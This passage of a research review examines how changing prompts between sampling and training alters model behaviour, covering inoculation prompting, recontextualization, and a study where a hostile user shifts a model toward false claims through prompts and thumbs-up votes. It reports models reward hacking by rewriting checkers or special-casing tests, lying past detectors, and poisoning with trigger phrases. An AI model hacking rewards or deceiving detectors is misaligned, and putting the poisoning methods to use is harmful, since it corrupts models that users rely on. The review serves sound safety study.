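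But low reliance doesn't guarantee a good lesson. In another HiLL example, the hint for the length of a trapezoid's diagonal gave the answer as "just above 25". The correct answer is exactly 25, so the hint nearly revealed it.

The penalty would also do little to stop a rater who wants real wags. If an instruction raises the chance of that claim from one in a million to one half without otherwise changing the answer's wording, the reliance is 13.1. HiLL divides reliance by the length of the output to avoid penalizing long solutions, so a 100-token answer has a reliance of 0.13 per token. At HiLL's settings, the instruction would lose only about a third of its score.

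### Rewording instructions for robots

In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026), the prompts describe the task in different words but contain no part of a solution. The trained models control robot arms from camera images and a written instruction. One model picked up a nearby mug when told to "close the microwave", but with the same weights it sometimes closed the door when told to "push on the microwave door until it shuts".

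A vision-language model finds these wordings by examining videos of failed attempts. In each of ten rounds, it proposes five new instructions per task, and the robot model tries each one ten times. Any instruction that works at least once goes into a pool. Reinforcement learning then uses both the pool and the ordinary instruction, and uses the ordinary instruction more often as its success rate rises. The reward depends on whether the robot completes the original task, so an instruction can be useful even if it describes the task badly.

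On three tasks with a real robot arm, the starting model succeeded in 15% of trials. After 128 practice attempts per task, ordinary training raised the success rate to 20%, and prompt-driven exploration raised it to 45%. Each figure comes from only 60 trials, but the difference between the two methods is large. In simulation, random rewordings of the instructions worked much less well, so the benefit depended on finding instructions that suited the model.

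These experiments also give the clearest measurement of how much success remains when the training prompt is removed. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model with only the single best instruction, it reached 65.4% success in training but 39.6% under the ordinary instruction. When they used the full pool and gradually returned to the ordinary instruction, it reached 59.6% in training and 63.8% under the ordinary instruction. The model also had 95% success on the microwave task with five paraphrases it had never seen.

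Language models benefited less from the method. On programming problems, they learned faster at first than with ordinary training but ended up performing worse, and on AIME 2026 they ended up performing equally well.

### Keeping the hint or removing it

Most of these methods keep the hint in the training prompt and rely on the model to carry over what it learns to prompts without hints. In *Beacon*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed the hint before updating the model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, with the option of writing code to crop, enhance or measure them. When all eight attempts at a question failed, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it and turned its verified solution into a hint that left out the answer. The model made eight more attempts with the hint, and the update paired these attempts with the original question, without the hint.

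The update multiplied each token's advantage by an importance weight to correct for the missing hint. If a hint raises a token's probability from 1% to 90%, the update reinforces that token in a successful sample with about a ninetieth of the usual weight. This keeps training stable but discards most of the signal from the tokens that depended on the hint.

Adding hints produced modest gains across 13 benchmarks. The average score rose from 57.1 to 57.6 with GRPO alone, and from 57.8 to 59.0 when training also rewarded the model for using code only when necessary. Neither comparison isolates the effect of removing the hint.

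Liao and colleagues isolated the effect of removing the hint from the prompt before the update. They trained Qwen3-4B on a set of very hard problems and tested it on six benchmarks without hints. Its average score was 59.2 when the hint stayed in the training prompt and 56.5 when they removed it for the update. They explain that removing the hint makes the update off-policy and less stable.

The robot experiments suggest the opposite. Updating only under the instruction that produced the attempt gave 45.0% success in training, updating only under the ordinary instruction gave 49.6%, and updating under both gave 59.6%. The combined update averages the two log-probabilities, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the kind of importance weight that Wang and colleagues use. A choice that would keep a ninetieth of its weight in *Beacon* would keep about a tenth here, shared between the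 two prompts.

The kind of prompt may explain the disagreement. A robot's correct movements for closing a microwave door still make sense if the instruction is worded differently. But a mathematical solution that relies on a plan may contain steps that seem arbitrary without it, so training on the solution without the plan teaches the model to make unexplained leaps. A claim that wags are real is closer to the robot case, because it reads as a natural answer to the question alone.

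### What the hint writer controls

In all these experiments, the hint influences which successful outputs the model produces and can be rewarded for. For the hardest problems, the hint largely determines them, since the model would produce almost none without it. The example from Qu and colleagues suggests that the hint can also influence content. Ideas from a human solution appeared in the model's unaided work, although the human text was only ever in the prompt and stayed there during the update. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* reports that also training the model to output the hint's text brought no benefit on its main test.

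But the hint writers could choose only how to lead the model to the correct answer, because any other answer earned no reward. A rater who both writes the prompt and scores the output has no such constraint, and could reward a false claim about wags as easily as a true one.

That rater would also lack an advantage that solvable problems provide. Stitching requires the unaided model to reach points similar to those in the guided samples. A correct solution follows from the problem itself, so an unaided model may well come near it. But nothing in "What is a wag?" suggests a real animal, and a model that begins by calling the wag imaginary has already diverged from the rewarded samples. The model in *POPE* also solved 0.6% of its hard problems unaided, almost 6,000 times the one-in-a-million rate assumed for answers that describe the wag as real, so it needed much less transfer before rewards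 on the bare prompt could sustain the training.

The designers also set up the training to help what the model learned with hints transfer to prompts without them. They mixed in prompts without hints, kept the hints weak and changed them as the model improved. A customer with a reward function could do all of this. A user with a thumbs-up button could write loose instructions and also vote on answers to the question alone, but couldn't control how the developer mixed those votes with everyone else's.

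## Experiments that change the prompt between sampling and training

The researchers who removed hints before the update rewarded only correct results. Other experiments have changed the prompt to alter a model's character, honesty or willingness to cheat, and those aims are closer to making it call wags real.

### Context distillation

Developers began deliberately changing the prompt between sampling and training in 2021. Anthropic researchers used a long prompt of example conversations to make a language model behave like a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They then trained the model to give the same output probabilities without the prompt as with it, and called the method context distillation.

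In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model answered a harmful request, criticized its answer using one of a set of written principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the original request and the rewritten answer, leaving out the principle and the criticism. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) similarly showed the model the text of the safety rules while it wrote its reasoning, but left them out of the training examples.

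In these methods, developers wrote instructions, the model wrote all the answers from them, and the answers became training data. The developers deliberately authored the answers through prompts, and they also controlled the training prompt.

Context distillation works even if nobody scores the outputs. When a trainer fine-tunes a model on its own unselected samples, under the prompt that produced them, the updates cancel out on average because the samples already follow the model's probabilities. When the two prompts differ, the updates pull the model's answers under the training prompt towards its answers under the sampling prompt. For a choice between two options, the average push on the raw score of one option is

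$$d - q$$

where $d$ is the share of training outputs that contain the option and $q$ is the model's probability of choosing it under the training prompt.

In the wag example, half of the samples under the added instruction call the wag real. If the trainer removes the instruction and keeps every sample, the push towards "real" under the bare prompt is almost exactly 0.5, even though no rater has voted. If the trainer removes the instruction and a rater discards the answers that call the wag imaginary, the push is almost 1. If the trainer keeps both the instruction and every sample, the push is 0.

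### Removing a request to cheat

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether removing an instruction from the prompt between sampling and training could teach a model to reward hack, even after they had screened out every example of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong, so code could pass them all only by treating the wrong test as a special case.

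For sampling, the researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and 28% of the resulting answers were hacks. They drew ten answers per problem and selected honest ones, then used a second model and read the answers themselves to remove any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples.

Training on these examples with the instruction still in the prompt reduced hacking, but training on them without the instruction raised hacking above its original level on new problems of the same kind.

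The researchers attribute this to the reasoning the model wrote before its code. Half of the honest answers included a mention of the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a note that one test was wrong. In one example, the model considered a workaround for the wrong test and then wrote the correct function. The filter checked only the code, but training also made this kind of reasoning more likely.

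Training on honest examples can increase hacking. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model considers special cases in 10% of its answers and uses them in 40% of those, so it hacks 4% of the time. In the training data, half the answers consider special cases and none use them. After training, the model might consider special cases in 50% of its answers and use them in 20% of those, so it would hack 10% of the time.

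The same reasoning could explain why the effect reversed in models that already hacked often. When the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers with the instruction removed, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, hacked less. But every model hacked more after training with the instruction removed than after training with it kept.

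These results also limit how much a rival explanation, subliminal learning, can account for. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text has no visible connection to the trait. This works mainly between copies of the same model, so it can't explain why the effect appeared in several models. It may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

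The explanation based on reasoning is plausible but incomplete. Several readers suggested testing it by training on the code alone, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable. They had seen the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They also used supervised training on selected samples, and GRPO might behave differently. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so reasoning that appears equally often in honest answers and hacks would largely cancel out. If talk about the tests were more common in the hacks, the update would discourage it. These predictions come from the formula for advantages, not from an experiment.

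The score favoured honest code every time, but the sampling prompt moved the model away from it. A person who writes prompts can therefore influence a model even when someone else rates the outputs accurately, provided the trainer removes the prompt's instruction before training.

### Training under a more permissive prompt

In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) change the prompt in the opposite direction. They sample outputs under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, score them as usual, and then pair them with a prompt that permits the misbehaviour for the update. The method is meant for rewards that favour misbehaviour and that developers can't easily fix.

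The expression $d - q$ may explain why it works. Few training outputs contain the misbehaviour because they are sampled under the strict prompt, so $d$ is low. The permissive training prompt makes $q$ high. Training can then make the misbehaviour less likely even though the reward favours it.

The researchers first reported the method in 2025, with four experiments.

| Task and model | What the flawed reward favoured | After ordinary training | After the prompt change |
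|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tasks with a stated scoring rule, GPT-4.1-mini | Gaming the rule | More gaming | 0.34 points less gaming on a 10-point scale |
| Python problems with a wrong test, GPT-4.1-mini | Passing the wrong test | Up to about 33% hacks | About 11% hacks |
| Emails checked by a lie detector, Llama-3.1-8B | Lies that the detector missed | Deception up by as much as 48.6 percentage points | Deception down by 1.7 points |
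| General assistant training, Qwen3-8B | Flattery as well as quality | About 15.5 on the intended score | About 16.5 on the intended score |

The first experiment is the most informative about raters because it covered every combination of three sampling prompts and three training prompts, which encouraged gaming, discouraged it or didn't mention it. Using the same prompt at both stages increased gaming, whichever prompt it was. Gaming fell only when the sampling prompt was stricter than the training prompt. Encouraging gaming during sampling but not during training raised the gaming score by 1.3 to 1.85 points, depending on the test prompt.

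The third experiment used GRPO, with a reward that ranked undetected lies above the truth and the truth above detected lies. The detector caught 70% of lies. When the researchers replaced it with one that caught 95%, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4% and raised the intended reward from 0.92 to 1.90. With the prompt change, deception fell only to 6.0% and the intended reward rose only to 1.71. Changing the prompt therefore makes training less effective when the reward is already sound.

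The result with the weaker detector should also be discounted somewhat, because some of the benefit came from weaker training. GRPO ignores some outputs whose probability has shifted too far from its value at sampling. The researchers calculated this shift between two different prompts, so many outputs exceeded the limits and did not contribute to training. They later found that random training prompts gave comparable results, and they now recommend a different calculation. The conference version's summary leaves out the lie detector and adds a task in which a model could overwrite the function that evaluates its code.

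The models also got worse at following instructions. In the lie-detector experiment, accuracy on IFEval began at 68%. It stayed near 65% with ordinary training but fell to about 51% in the worst run with a changed prompt. In the flattery experiment, it fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. This is probably because pairing honest answers with requests to lie trains the model to disregard requests. The models also became harder to make misbehave by asking. A rater who relies on instructions would then get fewer of the outputs they want from the next version of the model.

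### Requesting a trait in order to suppress it

Fixed datasets allow a simpler version of the same idea. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to a set of mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. They then put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and left the answers unchanged. Without that sentence at test time, the model trained this way almost always answered in English, though still often in capitals.

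In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added a request for Spanish to the training prompts for the Spanish answers only, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues propose that the request makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behavior in general. Every answer is in Spanish, so $d$ is 1. Under an ordinary prompt, $q$ starts near 0, so the push, $d - q$, is almost 1. The request raises $q$ close to 1 before training, which leaves the model little to learn about speaking Spanish. The same reasoning applies to a rater who leaves dictated text in the training prompt.

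The method also reduces emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model hostile or dishonest in unrelated conversations. The standard example is training on insecure code. Tan and colleagues placed "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples and almost eliminated the broader effect, while the model still learned to write insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar result for three models with 6.9 billion parameters, whose misalignment rates were 6.6% to 7.3% without a strong request of this kind and 0.2% to 0.3% with one.

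Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on code that passed only the visible test, restaurant ratings with a misleading pattern, flattery about mathematics, and rude replies on Reddit. Requesting the unwanted behaviour during training reduced it in all four settings. In four of the five cases examined, requests that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training reduced it more when used during training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

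In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on French text in a cipher that it couldn't write on request. Asking for the cipher therefore couldn't make the text more probable, and it didn't stop the model from learning the cipher. The method also failed for hate speech, which the model refused to write when asked.

In one exception, Wichers and colleagues found that the requests reduced the cheating Qwen2-7B learned on coding problems, even though none of them made the original model cheat before training. Small changes in wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In two settings, Wichers and colleagues saw signs that longer training weakens the effect.

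A model that stops agreeing with users' false claims doesn't necessarily start correcting them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation prompting rarely led models to correct such claims on a rebuilt set of mathematics questions. For example, a model might stop agreeing that wags are real but still not say that they are imaginary.

### When the request also changes the data

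Tan et al. and Wichers et al. used fixed answers, so the request changed only the prompt. In on-policy training, the request also changes what the model writes. The recontextualization researchers describe two opposing effects. When the prompt asks for lies, training on each lie has less effect on the model's general behavior, but the training data contains more lies. In the lie-detector experiment, asking for lies during both sampling and training was no better than using a neutral prompt for both.

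In a different experiment, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no transfer from prompted to unprompted behaviour. Models received a number puzzle in a Python file, along with a second file that checked the answer. They could solve the puzzle or hack the task by rewriting the checker, and the training reward didn't distinguish between the two. When the prompt included a request to hack throughout GRPO training, hacking rose to nearly 100% under that prompt. It almost disappeared when the researchers removed the request.

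The difference may come from how much the instruction left for the model to learn. The lie-detector reward favoured lies that the detector missed, so the model had to learn more than how to lie on request. A model that is asked to hack and rewrites a checker has much less to learn beyond following the request. No experiment has compared the two tasks directly, and the existing experiments also differ in other ways, including the models they used.

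Anthropic has used requests of this kind when training its production systems with reinforcement learning. Riché and colleagues cite a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that these requests reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. The models still hacked, but the hacking affected their behaviour elsewhere much less.

Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that a general request was enough in Anthropic's on-policy training, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific requests. This makes sense if a model learns more from hacks that the request makes less likely. A model that samples its own hacks under a general request will mostly produce hacks that are likely under that request, but a fixed dataset may contain a particular hack that the request does little to predict.

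### Traits tied to the training prompt

A trait that is absent under the bare prompt may still appear under other prompts. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) uses "conditionalization" to mean that a model learns to show a behaviour mainly when some feature of the training prompt is present. If every training example contains the same sentence, the model can learn to produce the trait only after that sentence, whatever the sentence means.

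They examined seven training set-ups and found that irrelevant sentences, such as facts about bismuth, often suppressed traits too. Asking for the unwanted trait often suppressed the wanted one as well. In one case, they trained a model to write playfully in French, with a fixed request for playfulness. Without the request, the model showed little of either trait. When they trained with thousands of rewordings of the request instead, the French mostly returned, and playfulness increased slightly.

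In most of the other set-ups, rewording the prompt made the unwanted trait come back more strongly. The results also varied, and in the test with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant sentences made the traits spread more widely. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of why inoculation prompting works, but they can't determine how much.

The protection can't come entirely from the model learning to misbehave only after the request. If it did, including the request at test time should remove the protection, but *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of it remains.

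A rater who wants the behaviour to transfer would do better to vary the wording of the instruction, which is the opposite of what a safety researcher would want. The model can easily tie the behaviour to a fixed instruction, and many different wordings make that harder. This fits the robot experiments, where behaviour transferred better with a varied pool of instructions than with a single one.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for prompts that bring a suppressed trait back. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions that asked for an unusual answer format and had answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. After training without any added request, 31% of answers to "What is your name?" in that format contained "Hitler". After training with the request "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the rate was close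 to zero without that sentence in the test prompt and close to 100% with it.

Related prompts also triggered the persona, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters", an instruction to do the opposite. The rates differed greatly between training runs, with some models at 0% and others at 90% under the first prompt. A different training request suppressed the persona more reliably, and the persona returned only under prompts very close to that request.

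The researchers also compared on-policy and off-policy examples directly. They instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to write obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each model's answers, keeping the instruction in the prompt. Training GPT-4.1 on its own unfiltered answers would have taught it almost nothing, so they first discarded every answer containing a word that started with the letter "a".

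They then asked the models questions unrelated to trivia and counted harmful or hostile answers. When the prompt contained the exact training instruction, the rate was 11.6% for the model trained on its own answers and 21.6% for the model trained on Qwen's. The first model gave no such answers under a similar harmless instruction or an opposite one. On-policy examples also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

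Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B on a wider range of texts and found more misalignment when the text was more surprising to the model. This supports the idea that training on text a model expects generalizes less. It also suggests that sampling on-policy and keeping the instruction during training provides some protection, because a model's own text is usually the least surprising to it.

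O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine misalignment more cleanly to prompts containing a marker. They added an invented token to a model's vocabulary and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing that token as the mark of a setting where AI systems may misbehave. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token at test time, broader misalignment was 17%, compared with 41% for a model trained with neither the documents nor the token. Using the token without the documents that gave it meaning did not reduce misalignment.

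The token didn't fully confine the misalignment, which also rose on prompts that resembled those from fine-tuning but didn't contain the token. The method also didn't work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A direct request for dangerous advice, in 64 different wordings, suppressed such advice better than the invented token did.

### Which pairings reach the bare prompt

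The experiments differ in their models, tasks and training methods, but the direction of the effect mostly follows from the two prompts.

| Sampling prompt | Training prompt | Effect on the behaviour under the bare prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the behaviour | Bare prompt | Strong increase, sometimes even after raters remove every example |
| Requests the behaviour | The same request | Anything from almost no change to a clear increase |
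| None, because the data are fixed | Requests the behaviour | Much smaller increase than with an ordinary training prompt |
| Discourages the behaviour | Permits or requests it | Decrease, or a smaller increase than in ordinary training |

The first row offers the most control, but the developer usually chooses the pairing and might create this one by accident. For example, if a user put the request in an early message and the developer's software stored only the last question and answer, the record would contain a plain question followed by a claim about wags that looked unprompted.

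The second row covers most raters who write prompts, and its evidence is the least consistent. These raters can make the behaviour more likely to appear under the bare prompt by varying the wording of the request and leaving some of the answer for the model to work out. If it doesn't appear there, it may still appear for later users whose questions happen to resemble the request.

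## An experiment where users control only prompts and votes

A user who asks a chatbot for a false claim and then upvotes it usually can't remove the request from the training record. Hillel and colleagues, the MIT team that invented the wag, ran the most direct test of what such a user can achieve. In their experiment, a hostile user writes prompts and votes on the answers but has no access to the training data or the model's weights. They released the study in July 2025 and later added a second training method and open-ended questions.

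### Setting up the choice

The user gives the model two statements about the wag and tells it to reply with one of them, chosen at random, and nothing else. In one example, the false statement describes an African jungle animal that forms close bonds with its family, and the harmless one describes a dog-walking app called Wag. The user upvotes the false statement and downvotes the harmless one.

Hillel and colleagues want the prompt to resemble the question later users will ask, so that what the model learns carries over. The prompt should also produce the false claim fairly often but not always, which matches the two factors in $p(1-p)$.

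The paper also argues, less convincingly, that a random choice helps because the method selects prompts where the log ratio between the model's probability and the reference copy's is near zero. But that ratio is zero for every prompt when training starts, so it can't explain the benefit.

The researchers first measured how often the models output the false statement. GPT-5 did so 43% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 46.67% and Zephyr-7B-beta 68%. By the two-way rule, all three rates give at least 87% of the maximum push, so the models' bias in random choices was not an obstacle here. The researchers did not train GPT-5, so its result shows only that a large commercial model would produce outputs that users could vote on.

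The main results come from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Of the 2,000 training records, 10% came from the simulated hostile user and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The researchers trained the model with KTO for one pass through the records, making about 61 updates in batches of 33. A typical batch had three or four hostile records. The run took less than an hour on one H100 GPU.

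### Choosing between two statements

After training, the researchers asked the model which of two statements about an invented animal was correct.

| Hostile records used in training | How often the model chose the false statement |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% |
| Request to choose at random | 51% |
| Request to choose at random, plus the question | 65% |
| The question alone, with the false answer supplied | 97% |

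Chance is 50% with two options, so the votes had moved the model from almost always rejecting the false statement to having no preference. When the hostile user's prompt included the question, the model modestly preferred the false statement. In log-odds, prompts and votes produced 46% of the shift that direct control of the outputs did, or 55% with the question included.

The researchers meant direct control as an upper limit, but it also shows roughly what would happen if a developer removed the instruction before the update, because the records would be much the same. The gap between 65% and 97% therefore suggests roughly how much keeping the instruction limited the effect.

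The model's general abilities hardly changed. Under direct control, its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. The method also worked for false financial news. A workshop poster by Hillel and colleagues reports a forced-choice rate of 86.7% for news when the prompts included the question.

### Answering without options

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer "What is a wag?" without any options. GPT-4o scored these answers out of 1, basing 70% of the score on whether the answer stated the false claim and 30% on subtler signs of influence. Success required at least 0.4, so subtle influence alone was never enough. After finding inconsistencies in GPT-4o's decisions, the researchers improved its instructions. They then reviewed most of its decisions in baseline runs and agreed with all the ones they reviewed.

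Under direct control, 93% of open-ended answers contained the false claim. With only prompts and votes, the invented facts appeared only when there were many hostile records, reaching 16% of answers with 5,000 hostile records in a set of 10,000. This took 25 times as many hostile records as direct control needed and had about a sixth of the effect. The poster by Hillel and colleagues reports lower figures, 11% for invented animals and 8% for false news, also with a large volume of training data.

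Varying the wording of the request raised the open-ended success rate by about 2.5 percentage points and made no significant difference in forced choice. This fits the evidence that varied instructions transfer better, but the gain is small compared with the gap between 16% and 93%.

The low figure for news may partly reflect the questions. One false headline reported an emergency interest rate rise by the Federal Reserve, and the matching question asked what the Federal Reserve is. Even a model that fully accepted the headline would be unlikely to mention it. The wag question doesn't have this problem, because any answer has to describe the wag.

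The insecure coding habit transferred much better and appeared in 60% of open-ended answers. The task was to write a short program that contacts a website, and the hostile user upvoted versions that switched off a standard security check. Hillel and colleagues don't isolate the reason for the difference. One possible reason is that any program that contacts a website either keeps the check or switches it off, so the model faces the choice that the votes trained even when the request is ordinary, whereas a question about wags doesn't present a similar choice between two set answers. By the time the model reaches that choice, it has also written several lines of code that look much the same with or without the hostile instruction. The insecure setting also occurs in real code, so before training the model probably produced it far more often than any claim about wags. But this was a single coding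 habit, and others may transfer less well.

In their abstract, Hillel and colleagues call the vulnerability "not loss-specific" because the effects also appeared with DPO, though they were much smaller than with KTO. The weights in the two loss functions don't explain the difference, since at the start of training a DPO pair pushes each of its outputs about twice as hard as a KTO vote does. The researchers had to adjust some DPO settings to keep training stable, which may have contributed to the smaller effects.

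### Whether ordinary feedback dilutes the votes

Hillel and colleagues found that the effect depended more on the number of hostile records than on their share of the data. This matters because a single user could hardly supply 10% of the feedback for a popular product, but might well supply 200 votes. Adding ordinary feedback didn't eliminate the effect and, according to the poster, even helped the learned behaviour generalize.

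In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents where a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model output gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

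The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many hostile examples this took.

One of their smaller experiments suggests why dilution might not help. When they put more hostile examples in each batch, the attack took more of them in total to succeed. They suspect that it takes a certain number of separate updates containing hostile examples. If so, ordinary feedback could strengthen an attack by spreading the hostile examples across more updates. With batches of 33, 200 hostile records would appear in about 59 updates in a set of 2,000 records, and in about 170 in a set of 20,000. Nobody has tested this explanation on votes.

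Both studies used ordinary data that probably didn't contradict the hostile records. A trigger phrase is rare by design, and UltraFeedback is unlikely to contain questions about wags. If thousands of ordinary users asked what the Federal Reserve is and upvoted accurate answers, their votes would directly counter the hostile votes for false answers. The hostile share of votes on a popular topic could therefore matter a great deal.

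Souly and colleagues also gave their attacker full control over the text, which the hostile user lacks. They did not test whether the triggers would survive realistic safety training after pretraining. In one experiment, a trigger that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

### How realistic the records are

The main text of the study says that the model always generates the outputs, but according to the appendix, a script assembled the training set from stored prompts and statements, with the votes assigned in advance. This makes little difference for the wag, because a statement that the model copies word for word is the same text as one that a script inserts. Real logs, however, would also include answers that mix the false claim with correct information or add comments. The judge counted such answers when measuring how often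 models output the false claim, but the scripted training set leaves them out.

The amount of work is still realistic. Because KTO also uses downvotes, 200 records take only 200 conversations. At the measured elicitation rates, a user who could only upvote would need about 290 to 470 conversations to collect 200 upvotes.

The researchers trained on all the records as one fixed batch and sampled no new outputs during training, so the updates were not strictly on-policy. The study still tests the on-policy restriction, because that restriction doesn't depend on how recently the outputs were sampled.

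A single batch may also understate what a user could do over several rounds. Suppose the developer released the updated model and collected votes again, and 16% of its answers to "What is a wag?" now described a real animal. The user could drop the instruction and upvote those answers. At 16%, the push is more than half its maximum, and because the answers would be sampled from the bare prompt, the second round wouldn't depend on transfer. Hillel and colleagues ran only one round, so this is untested.

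### A preference or a belief

According to the argument about copied words, dictated text mainly teaches a model which statement to choose. If so, the model should do well when a test offers both statements and badly when it has to produce the claim unaided. The results fit this pattern.

A simpler explanation is that forced choice is an easier test. A small shift towards the false claim can be enough for a model to choose it over one other statement, but far too small for the model to prefer it to every other possible answer to an open question. The published percentages allow a rough check if we assume that training shifts the log-odds of the false claim by the same amount in both tests. Direct control shifted them by 6.4 in forced choice and brought the claim to 93% of open-ended answers, so the claim would have started at about 2%. Prompts and votes with the question included shifted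 the log-odds by 3.6, which would raise the claim from 2% to about 43% of open-ended answers. The actual figure was 16%, even with 25 times as many hostile records.

So the model seems to have learned less from the votes about answering freely than about making forced choices, as predicted. This inference is fairly loose, because the researchers used a lower learning rate and three passes through the data for the open-ended tests, since the model could otherwise collapse under KTO. The forced-choice figures may also not behave like simple probabilities.

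Even in the forced-choice test, the model might have learned something other than a view about wags. Three of the four request wordings quoted in the study mention the false statement first, and so does the sample test question. If that order was common, some of the effect could come from a habit of choosing the first option. The false options in the test were also based on the facts used in training, so the model may have favoured familiar wording. Asking it to choose between statements about an animal that never appeared in training would help separate these possibilities.

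Hillel and colleagues describe the changes as "durable knowledge-level updates", which is a strong description for results that come mostly from forced choice. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model treats an implanted claim as knowledge by checking whether it uses the claim in related tasks, keeps it under challenge, and represents it internally in a similar way to a true statement. The wag study included no such tests, but one could ask the model, without mentioning wags, to plan a wildlife survey in an African jungle, or have a second model argue for several turns that wags don't exist.

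Different tests are necessary because a model can accept a claim in one kind of question and reject it in another, as Slocum and colleagues found. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents per false fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Many plausible falsehoods passed most of the tests. But a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems and still identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

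They also found that varied documents were a main reason the implanted facts carried over to new contexts. The hostile user's statements are much less varied. Each repeats that the wag is an African jungle animal and adds a detail, such as three tails or an ability to swim. But Slocum and colleagues found that claims are easier to implant when little in the model's earlier training contradicts them, as is the case with claims about wags.

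### Related experiments and replies

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran the closest one in *Alignment Tampering*, but they built the choice between two kinds of answer into the model instead of the prompt. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a request contained the words "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned AI or a worse answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked sampled answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But the answers with "AI" usually ranked higher in the experiment because they were better.

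Training on these rankings raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%, with both PPO and DPO. The training outputs were real samples from the model, and the test requests came from the same dataset as the training requests, so the behaviour didn't have to generalise far. This suggests that DPO can amplify a two-way choice, and that the hostile user's weak results in open-ended answers come from moving from the sampling prompt to the bare prompt. But the two studies differ in many other ways, and the raters in this one weren't trying to promote anything.

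The original experiment is also narrow. Hillel and colleagues tested two invented animals, four news headlines and one coding habit, and acknowledge that this choice of content may have influenced the results. They contacted major AI companies about the problem before publishing.

Others have since treated the method as a plausible threat without adding measurements. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, says users could gradually shift a model by eliciting undesirable answers and giving them a thumbs-up, without breaking into a company's systems. Users can also reward such answers without planning to shift the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a logged conversation in which a real user got a model to answer a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its refusals, and then gave positive feedback.

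## Feedback training in deployed products and services

Hillel and colleagues trained their model directly on individual votes. Many developers instead use ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how raters would score an output, and then reward the main model according to those predictions. A reward model can apply a general preference to prompts that no rater wrote, but using one also makes it harder for a rater to request a particular output and have training reinforce it.

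### Paid raters who write prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors wrote the first prompts, wrote example answers, and ranked four to nine outputs per prompt. The prompts for these rankings came from both contractors and customers, but the 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning came only from customers, with at most 200 from each user.

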